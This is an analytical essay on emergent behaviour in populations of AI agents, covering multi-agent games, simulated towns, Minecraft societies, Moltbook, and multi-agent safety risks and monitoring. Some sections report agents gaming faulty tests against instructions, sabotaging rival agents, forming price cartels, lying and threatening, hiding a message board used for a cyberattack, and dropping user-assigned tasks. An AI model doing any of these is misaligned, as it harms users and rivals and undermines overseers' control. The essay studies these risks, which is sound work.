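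| Curriculum | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random battles | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Language model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Replay, first scoring rule | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Replay, second scoring rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The second battle is the strongest evidence for using video, since every other method failed almost completely. In the first battle, random choice did about as well as video, possibly because marines appeared in roughly 70% of the random battles and in only one of those chosen with video. The replay methods did worse than no curriculum, but they were designed for single agents, so their failure is weak evidence against numerical scores in general.

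All these agents used the same default training settings. With the best known settings for each test battle, PPO without any curriculum beat the video method on two of the three. But finding those settings took about 1,700 trials per battle, roughly 100 times as much play as the whole video curriculum. The video method is therefore a way to prepare agents for unknown tasks with relatively little training, though it is a poor substitute for careful tuning when the task is known.

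It is also less open-ended than its title suggests. The enemy troops never learn, so they cannot create new challenges as the hiders and seekers did for each other. The video model can only choose from 12 fixed maps at up to ten levels of difficulty, so there are at most 120 different lessons.

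## Societies of language-model agents

In most societies of language-model agents, the models' weights never change, unlike in self-play training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes such an agent as a language model and a "harness", a program that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of its state. Anything the agent learns while it runs has to be stored in its memories, its messages to other agents or the files they share, so deleting these would return it to its starting point.

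Emergence is also harder to judge here than in hide-and-seek, because language models are trained on many descriptions of people making friends, dividing up work and following fashions. If a group of agents does these things, the behaviour may have come from their interactions, or the model may be repeating patterns from that text.

### A town with 25 inhabitants

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built Smallville, a simulated town with 25 agents, on an early ChatGPT model. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description of its job and relationships. Its history soon became too long to fit in a prompt, so the researchers gave it a "memory stream", a dated list in plain English of what it had done and noticed. Whenever the agent had to act, the program scored its memories and put the best ones into the prompt:

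score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room 2 and asking someone on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Isabella, who works in the town's café, is planning the decorations for a party and has only three memories:

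| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty (just now) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Maria offered to help decorate (yesterday) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.1 |
| A friend's relationship ended (two days ago) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Maria's offer scores highest, although it is neither the newest memory nor the most important.

The agents also drew conclusions from their memories, which Park and colleagues call reflection. This happened whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which was two or three times a day. The program gave the model the agent's latest 100 memories and prompted it for three questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question, prompted the model for insights, and added these to the memory stream. When a user asked a student called Klaus whom he would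 like to spend an hour with, the version without reflection chose the neighbour he met most often, while the version with reflection chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

In a test of the memory system, 100 people ranked answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full agents ranked first, agents without reflection second, and agents with no access to their memories last, below crowdworkers playing the same characters. The memory system clearly helped, but believability is a low standard for a study of societies, because fictional characters can also be believable.

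Smallville is best known for a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold it and told none of the others. After two game days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, including Isabella, and five of the 12 guests she was expecting came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. Over the same two days, the number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

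The party was the researchers' idea, but the spread of the news and the guests' arrival were emergent in the weak sense. The model's training text still influenced what the agents said. One agent described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, which was written by the economist of the same name. Training the model to follow instructions had probably also made the agents too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, and after hearing ideas such as a Shakespeare reading, she said that she was very interested in literature. Her memories had changed her behaviour, but an agreeable model was likely to move in that direction anyway.

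### Roles and taxes in Minecraft

A year later, the company Altera put larger groups of agents into the building game Minecraft. Its report, *Project Sid* (2024), describes agents with ten modules running at the same time, including ones for memory, speech and goals. A central module made the main decisions and passed them to the rest. Without it, an agent might agree to a request for a pickaxe and then go exploring instead.

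In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities had 20 minutes to survive and create an efficient village. Every few seconds, each agent set itself a new goal, based partly on what the others seemed to be doing. Altera then had GPT-4o read these goals and name each agent's role. The agents had become farmers, miners, guards and engineers, and they mostly kept those roles. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. When Altera removed the module that kept track of other agents, the roles became more alike and did not last.

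That control is good evidence that the division of labour depended on the agents' interactions. The roles themselves are less impressive, because a language model would probably list the same ones if asked. Agents given the goal of an artistic village became curators and collectors, and those given the goal of a martial one became scouts and strategists. The merchants in DeepMind's fruit market are better evidence that a role can emerge without prior examples, because those agents had not been trained on text about trade.

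Another experiment gave 25 agents a tax law requiring them to put about 20% of their possessions into a shared chest. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes. Halfway through, the taxpayers voted on changes to the law, which an election manager had drafted from their comments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Payments stayed the same when Altera kept the law fixed, so the campaigners affected payments by changing the law, which the agents then obeyed. The experiment doesn't show that agents can invent such institutions, because Altera supplied the tax, the vote and the election manager.

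The largest run that Altera analysed had 500 agents, including 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. Agents counted as direct converts once they had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as indirect converts if they had only said "pasta" or "spaghetti", even in passing. Altera reports that the number of converts was still rising after two hours, but it could not have fallen, because an agent could never stop being counted as a convert. Altera acknowledges that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing.

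### Agreeing on a name

A meaningless convention is harder for agents to copy from human text. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

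The whole group settled on one letter by about round 15 with three of the four models tested, and took longer with the fourth, which was the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents were rewarded only for matching in pairs, so agreement across the group was emergent in the weak sense. The convention existed only in the agents' memories, unlike the code invented by the agents that Mordatch and Abbeel trained in 2017, which was stored in their weights.

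The groups also developed preferences that the individual agents lacked. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no detectable preference. A bias appeared by its third choice:

| First meeting | Second meeting | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 85% of the time |
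| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two rows describe the same history with the letters swapped, so the percentages would be the same if the agents were unbiased. Averaged over the likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time at this point. Choosing M more often led to more successful matches on M, which made agents even more likely to choose M next. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

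Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

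These results partly answer the objection about training text. People have no custom of preferring M to Q, and thresholds as far apart as 2% and 67% do not look like a copy of human behaviour. The results do not answer the objection for the agents' tendency to coordinate, because the prompt asked the model to predict the next move of a player who wanted points, and a model trained on human writing would predict that such a player will try to match. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which individual agents had overwhelmingly preferred from the start.

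### When matching behaviour is a norm

People can behave alike without sharing a norm, as when everyone on a street carries an umbrella because it is raining. Queuing is a norm because people in a queue also expect one another to queue and think that they should. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that most studies of language-model societies observe only matching behaviour, so they also asked agents what others typically do and what one ought to do.

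Twelve agents, in groups of four, played a game with mixed motives. In each of 20 rounds an agent had 10 tokens and could put any number into a common fund. The program multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent received

(10 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 4,

where c is its own contribution. If all four give everything, each ends with 16 tokens. If one gives nothing while the others give everything, it ends with 22 and they end with 12. Each token that an agent contributes costs it 1 and returns only 0.4.

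The agents came to agree on both questions, though more closely on what was typical than on what was right. Their answers also predicted their behaviour. On average, an agent that thought it should have given five more tokens raised its next contribution by about one token. GPT-4o-mini's answers about what it should give, however, did not predict its next contribution, and it left that question blank a quarter of the time. Its agents therefore provide less evidence of a norm, although they settled on steady contributions much like the others.

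The researchers then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose stated standard was half the group's. Within five rounds, the newcomers' contributions and stated standards had moved towards the group's. They came closer when the group had been playing for 20 rounds rather than 10.

Asking the agents questions affected their behaviour, because they saw their own earlier reports when making the next decision. This raised contributions with all four models, by between 0.58 and 1.39 tokens. The prompts also suggested that the agents consider what the group seemed to expect, which comes close to telling them to follow norms. And a model could have learned from human text both to cooperate and to give suitable reasons for it. Muralidharan and colleagues have a better test of whether a group has a norm, but it cannot show where the norm came from. The models were also small or old by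 2026 standards.

### From small groups to large ones

Most of these groups had fewer than 50 agents. The three naming-game researchers and a new colleague then studied group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). To make large populations practical to simulate, they first recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. With a memory of five meetings, there are 1,365 such histories. The simulation then looked up these probabilities instead of running the model each time, and its results closely matched those from smaller groups of live agents.

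Larger populations were more predictable. In a small group, a lucky early run for one word can decide the outcome, but in a large group luck averages out and the favoured word always wins, provided the group can agree. In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the populations grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test on one agent, or on five, would have wrongly predicted the choice of larger groups.

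Other social processes stop working as a population grows. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, split the effect of a process such as gossip into two parts:

effect = (share of decisions it reaches) × (change in each decision it reaches).

In a simulation with simple programmed agents, an agent that had been cheated told four others, chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which the agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%. If hearing gossip makes an agent 60 percentage points less likely to help a cheat, the average effect across all decisions would fall from 45 points to less than 1, even though the agents had not changed. With a public record instead of private gossip, about 93% of decisions remained informed. The population at which gossip failed was proportional to the number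 of agents each message reached multiplied by how long the message lasted.

Wu and Xiao found the same collapse with language models. In a group of eight, gossip about one agent scripted to cheat led to ten punishments, some of which set off others. In a group of 64, the gossip reached none of 945 decisions.

The wording of the gossip also mattered. Agents showed no detectable response to the stated population when the prompt gave only the number of complaints about a partner, but they did respond when it also gave the percentage, since five complaints are 12.5% of a population of 40 but only 0.5% of a population of 1,000. The agents could have worked out the percentage themselves. The rate at which one model helped partners it knew nothing about also rose from about 60% to 93% within days, though the model's name stayed the same, so exact rates measured in such societies may soon be out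 of date.

Conformity seems to persist better than gossip as societies grow. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compares groups of 20 to 500 agents and reports that the majority's influence stayed about the same or became stronger in larger groups, while the effect of the models' own bias tended to weaken. Results from a society of 25 agents therefore may not hold for one of 10,000, and the difference could go in either direction.

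### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Most of its members also worked as personal assistants or coding agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage with claimed totals of over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. By those totals, well over a million agents had never started a discussion.

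Moltbook posts that seemed to show conscious or conspiring machines made headlines around the world, but many may not have come from agents. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with a key to the site's programming interface could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. The site did have a rule against human users, but it was evidently easy to break.

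Even without the human posts, the behaviour on Moltbook could come from the site's instructions to agents or from the models themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026) separates the two by comparing behaviour before and after the site changed its instructions. The amount of posting, commenting, voting and spam depended on the instructions and sometimes changed overnight. The agents' flattering tone, limited vocabulary and similar personalities stayed the same, so these probably came from the models. The agents hardly ever argued or returned one another's attention.

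Other studies found more social behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts drifted from their declared personalities. They also objected when others broke a community's customs. Hostile comments early in a discussion led to more hostility later, although the agents usually withdrew from quarrels instead of escalating them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports many of the statistical patterns found in human communities.

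These findings are compatible, because a forum can statistically resemble a human one without much conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that short chains of contacts linked the agents, as they do people, but raises the possibility that the interaction was mostly a thin imitation of human behaviour online. Language models are trained on text from many human forums, so the objection about training text is especially strong here. Moltbook's size also did little to make it open-ended. Its agents had no common problem to solve, and upvotes, the nearest thing to a reward, carried little information about quality.

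### Teams with a task, and how cheating spreads

A team of agents working on one problem usually has some way to check its work, such as a set of tests for a computer program. The check lets agents recognise a good solution and build on it, which the members of Smallville and Moltbook had no reliable way to do. The team can also stop when it has solved the problem. But a check can have flaws, and an agent that finds one can pass it on to the others.

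*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its predictions and analysis fixed in advance. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Cheating violated the agents' explicit instructions, whereas box surfing in hide-and-seek broke no rule of the game.

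Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The results below come from several of them:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
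| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |

The study's total of 20,111 counts each agent once for every round it worked, so the number of separate agents was closer to 12,000.

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission, or it may show the agent how to pass the test. The evidence suggests that both matter. A single sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, with no example to copy. Agents also often copied cheats marked as rejected, which gave them a method but no permission.

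Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The clearest case of cheating starting by itself was in teams of 4 and 16 agents that began with an empty record. In the first round, 33% cheated, mainly because their instructions included the sentence about acceptance.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No work carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The small-team experiments are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because they changed one thing at a time,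 whereas Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random.

The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

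The tasks were also small, and each agent worked on its own copy of a problem, so the teams only partly resemble a large group building one solution together. Vaid cites a closer example, a case study of research swarms by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but could not stop it. A team that depends on shared work may be more exposed than Smallville was, because its members have a good reason to copy whatever passes the check.

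Because the agents' weights were fixed, a habit of cheating could last only as long as the text that carried it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid leaves open whether cheating would last longer if accepted cheats entered a permanent shared memory or a later model's training data.

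## What the cases share, and what follows for open-ended populations

Researchers have built shared worlds for as few as two simulated wrestlers and as many as a claimed 2.8 million language-model agents. Nobody has shown that any of these worlds would keep producing new behaviour indefinitely. The table compares nine of them with a newer one, *TerraLingua* (2026), in which language-model agents must find food, live for at most 100 time steps, and can leave written notes that remain after they die.

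| Case | Agents | Reward | Do weights change? | What emerged | What designers supplied | Where growth stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestlers | 2 | Movement at first, then winning | Yes | Ducking, charging, sidestepping | Bodies, arenas, the early movement reward | Agents adapted to familiar opponents |
| OpenAI Five | 10 | Winning, gold, towers and more | Yes | Coordinated attacks | Scripts, detailed rewards, 17 heroes | Levelled off below a fresh run |
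| Neural MMO | Up to 1,024 | Staying alive | Yes | Wider foraging, separate territories | Food, water, attacks | Nothing new in kind after foraging and fighting |
| Hide-and-seek | 2 to 6 | Hiding or finding | Yes | Forts, ramp use, box surfing | Boxes, ramps, locks, time to prepare | After six stages |
| Apple harvesting | 12 | Apples | Yes | Overharvesting, then removing rivals | A regrowth rule, a beam | Harvest ended slightly above its first level |
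| AlphaStar | 12 learners | Winning, following human strategies | Yes | Counter-strategies | Human games, the league | Training ended after 44 days |
| XLand | Up to 3 per game | Meeting generated goals | Yes | Experimenting with objects | Objects, building blocks for goals | Its successor slowed after about a month |
| Smallville | 25 | None | No | Spread of news, new acquaintances | Characters, memory system, the party | Test lasted two game days |
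| Moltbook | 2.8 million claimed | Upvotes | No | Some shared customs | The site's instructions | Little real exchange |
| TerraLingua | 20 at the start | None | No | Shared plans, attempts at government | Food, lifespans, personalities, notes | Runs ended at 3,000 steps or extinction |

When training changed the agents' weights, new strategies arose mostly in response to other agents that were also learning. In hide-and-seek, seekers had no use for ramps until hiders built forts. The environment also had to contain something worth learning, which is why Suarez called competition a "curriculum magnifier". Varied games kept agents from settling for a crude habit. Scale mattered too, since hide-and-seek agents trained with small batches never learned ramp defence.

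These patterns have exceptions. POET's walkers improved without meeting, and the fruit merchants emerged from trade, where both sides gain. The number of agents is the least reliable factor, as Moltbook and the largest Neural MMO maps showed.

TerraLingua suggests that shared records can partly serve the purpose that changing weights serve elsewhere. In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average and each agent wrote 5.3 notes. When agents could write notes but not read them, they wrote only 3.3 each, helped one another less and were more aggressive than in any other version, though aggression was still rare. These populations nevertheless lasted longer, 2,251 steps, possibly because the agents had less to process. With plentiful food and a longer memory, populations survived for only 419 steps. The longer memory may be the cause, because it also shortened survival when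 food was scarce. Each version had only five runs, so small differences mean little.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. The products, or artifacts, can be anything that comes in a sequence, such as the successive policies of an agent in training. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The conditions are:

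- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In words, something harder to predict is always still to come, and seeing more of the past always helps. Here are some invented errors for a person watching hide-and-seek:

| Stages seen so far | Error on forts | Error on ramp use | Error on ramp defence |
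|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Running and forts | – | 2 | 4 |
| Running, forts and ramp use | – | – | 3 |

The errors rise along each row and fall down each column, so both conditions hold within the table. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but stops being learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

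No finite record can show that novelty will last for ever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. They put the horizon of AdA, XLand's successor, at about one month of training, after which the limited tasks and the size of the network constrained it. They also count self-play in Go and Dota 2 as open-ended, but narrow.

They do not apply their definition to hide-and-seek, but it gives a fairly clear answer. Box surfing was the last real surprise, so novelty in the strict sense ended there, even though one more stage followed. An observer who gave up during the long wait before box surfing would have concluded that novelty ended at ramp defence, so the answer depends on the observer's patience as well as on the game.

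Language models are harder to judge. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot keep surprising an observer who has learned to predict that text. They allow an exception if the model can combine ideas in its prompt and something outside it checks the results. TerraLingua's notes are an attempt to meet the first condition. In one run, records of first meetings led to proposals for collaboration, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. Such a history makes later notes easier to predict, as learnability requires.

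Another run looks less open-ended. Around step 2,600, notes appeared ordering everyone to report to a command hub. Manifestos for freedom followed, then new orders threatening destruction for unauthorised collaboration. *TerraLingua* presents the sequence as cultural change, but it also resembles the cycle of moves in rock-paper-scissors, and an observer who had seen one full cycle could guess what came next.

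The researchers had a Claude model score each note's novelty against all the earlier ones. This tests only the novelty half of the definition, so unrelated notes could also score highly. To test learnability, the researchers could have a model predict new notes from shorter and longer histories, and check whether the longer histories improved its predictions.

### The argument from precedent

People who worry about large populations of agents often reason from experiments like these that competition creates pressures nobody chose, agents respond with strategies nobody planned, and designers find out late. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite hide-and-seek in this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and warn that the same process could get out of control once AI systems adapt to one another outside the laboratory.

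The games do show pressures that nobody chose, such as the one that led hiders to lock the ramps. However, the pressure faded once there were no good counter-strategies left in a small game world. Jiang describes the same limit in simulators generally, where learning ends once the agent has mastered a fixed set of environments. Markets and shared codebases are much less bounded, so the games are poor evidence of how far new behaviour would develop there.

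It is also less obvious where competition would act on language-model agents, since most keep the same weights while they work. Hammond and colleagues point to the choices of developers and users, who copy some models and abandon others. They describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents playing a social dilemma could inherit successful strategies from the previous generation. The outcome of selection evidently depended heavily on the model. Populations of Claude cooperated 80% to 90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4's cooperation started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini's was frequently below 60%.

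Training can also change agents' weights before they meet. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would replace hand-written roles for agents with training in coordination, much as training had replaced hand-written prompts for reasoning. A year later, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reported that companies were training models to work as helpers under another agent's direction.

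Anderson also recounts that Anthropic trained one of its Claude models to run a business and resist hostile agents. In a simulated market, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic left this training out of a later model and the behaviour disappeared, though other differences between the models could have contributed. This example is much closer to the case that matters than hide-and-seek is.

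One objection to the claim about unplanned strategies is that skills from hide-and-seek hardly transferred to other tasks. A dangerous trick is less worrying if it works only in the game where an agent learned it. This is somewhat reassuring about agents trained from random weights, but less so about language models, which already have a wide range of skills when they enter an environment.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a Claude model that each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another. Some disabled their rivals' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, or disguised their own code as another agent's. They needed no practice because the model already contained knowledge of how to attack computers.

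These agents may have been recalling human methods, whereas the hiders had to discover what a ramp was for. That difference is a good reason not to treat hide-and-seek as a forecast for language models, but it gives little reason to worry less. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, and those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Customers would pay more whether or not the agents had read about cartels. Reliance on human knowledge does make agents' behaviour easier to predict, since people can list the known ways of cheating in advance but could not have listed box surfing.

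The designers' delay in noticing new behaviour is well documented in the games, from box surfing to the ring attack on KataGo. Anderson describes a similar delay in a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a cyberattack on another company through a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents later set up another. But OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the delay doesn't show what monitoring would have missed.

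Language-model agents are easier to monitor than the hiders because they often write down their reasoning. One of the sabotaging agents in Anthropic's experiment openly described its plan as camouflage. People can therefore reduce the risk of late discovery if they read the logs and the agents don't learn to hide their plans.

The evidence gives reason to expect unplanned strategies wherever agents compete and can adapt, through changes to either their weights or the text they share. It does not show that such strategies would keep growing in number or amount to general intelligence.

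### What multi-agent training might do to agents' goals

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo sets out the possible dangers as separate claims, not all of which he endorses. One is that competition between people probably drove the development of deception, manipulation and the desire for power, so competition between agents might do the same, and an AI trained only to answer questions might be safer. Another is that a carefully designed reward offers little protection, because agents in a group learn much of what they know from dealing with one another rather than from the reward.

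Ngo also doubts that later training on real tasks would always remove a dangerous motive. Suppose an agent has learned to hoard resources, and its developers then train it to manage a company. It might lose the habit, or it might learn to behave well until it has more power. Its behaviour would look the same for a while in either case.

A reader of Ngo's article replied that honesty arose from group life too. Another thought this depended on conditions that AI training might not reproduce, such as the genes people share with their relatives. Both readers seem partly right, since group training produced aggression in the apple harvesters and cooperation in Baker's reciprocating agents, depending on the rules. Ngo has proposed selecting for obedience during multi-agent training, but describes the ideas in *Shaping safer goals* as speculative brainstorming. An agent might also learn to obey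 only because obedience helps it achieve another goal.

A different response is to train prosocial agents, which look for outcomes that benefit everyone but do not let others exploit them. The argument for this is that unconditional altruists would lose out in competitive markets, while selfish agents would ruin shared resources. Baker's agents are the closest demonstration of this approach. Hammond and colleagues suggest arranging training environments so agents learn simple forms of cooperation before harder ones.

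People do not always want agents to cooperate, since price-fixing is also cooperation. OpenAI believes that training agents as helpers made them more willing to defer to one another in the incident that Anderson describes. Training against exploitation carries the opposite risk, as the lying business agent showed. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques describes a more direct use for multi-agent training. Because users adapt to a model's defences, she trains models against attackers that also adapt, instead of against a fixed set of requests.

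Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in one another's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and in collusion they cooperate when they shouldn't. Anthropic's experiments contain all three. The sabotage was conflict, and the price-fixing was collusion. Miscoordination occurred when teams of 80 agents, running on two older models, proposed 876 and 980 changes to a shared computer game but merged few of them.

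Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely: private information, network structure, selection, feedback loops, lack of trust, security weaknesses and "emergent agency", meaning that a group may have capabilities or goals that none of its members has. In early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, so this part of their warning was mostly a forecast.

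Ngo had earlier found few compelling explanations of how a large group of well-behaved AIs could cause a catastrophe. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* offers one possible mechanism, though for misalignment rather than catastrophe. It reports that individually aligned agents can pull one another into a misaligned state and stay there. A few hostile agents can push the group into this state, and the group does not recover when they stop.

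Others see signs that agents will develop institutions to handle such problems. TerraLingua's agents shared energy, divided up work and wrote rules, and hostile acts were rare. The researchers attribute some of this friendliness to how companies train language models, so it may not have come from living together. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, 98% of runs with Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

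Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence, because its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace. All three agents were copies of one model, which may make agreement easier. The peace also did not always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 runs the agents created a kind of institution that nobody had authorised. They held a contest to decide whose version of the program was fastest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set.

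### Measurements that could give early warning

A test on one agent can sometimes predict what a population of agents will do, if the test describes the agent's surroundings properly. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) showed a small language model a political post and told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. For each combination of m and k, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share the post, then used the answers to predict how the post would spread among 1,000 such agents.

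How often the model shared a post depended on both the number and the proportion of accounts that supported it. When 2 of 10 accounts supported a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time, but with 20 of 100 it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used both the number and the proportion closely matched full simulations, including the point at which a few more initial sharers made a post spread widely through the network. Predictions based on the proportion alone were often wrong.

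These agents had no memory and only one decision to make. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance. It might show how easily a known form of cheating would spread through a team, but it would not have revealed box surfing.

To find unfamiliar behaviour, researchers need to look at what agents do to their surroundings, as OpenAI did when it tracked boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek. For agents on a computer network, the equivalents might be locked accounts, new background processes and unexpected shared files. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses a language model to read agents' logs and count seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, betrayal and power-seeking. These counts let researchers compare groups, but a new behaviour may not fit any of the seven labels.

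The definition of open-endedness suggests a way around this. A monitor could keep predicting what the agents will do next, and its developers could track its errors. If the errors grew and longer logs no longer reduced them, people would be losing their understanding of the system, even if nobody could yet name what had changed. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system whose products people can no longer understand is no longer open-ended for them and may be unsafe.

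Measuring how alike the agents are would also help. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. The same uniformity is dangerous when resources are limited. In one run, agents that shared a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Mixing different models might prevent this, and developers could test this by comparing mixed groups with uniform ones.

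Finally, researchers can give the same task to one agent and to a group. Anthropic split the facts needed for a decision among four agents so that the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, while groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. Few developers publish comparisons like this. In August 2026, Anderson found only one multi-agent test, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, in the safety documents that companies release with their models.
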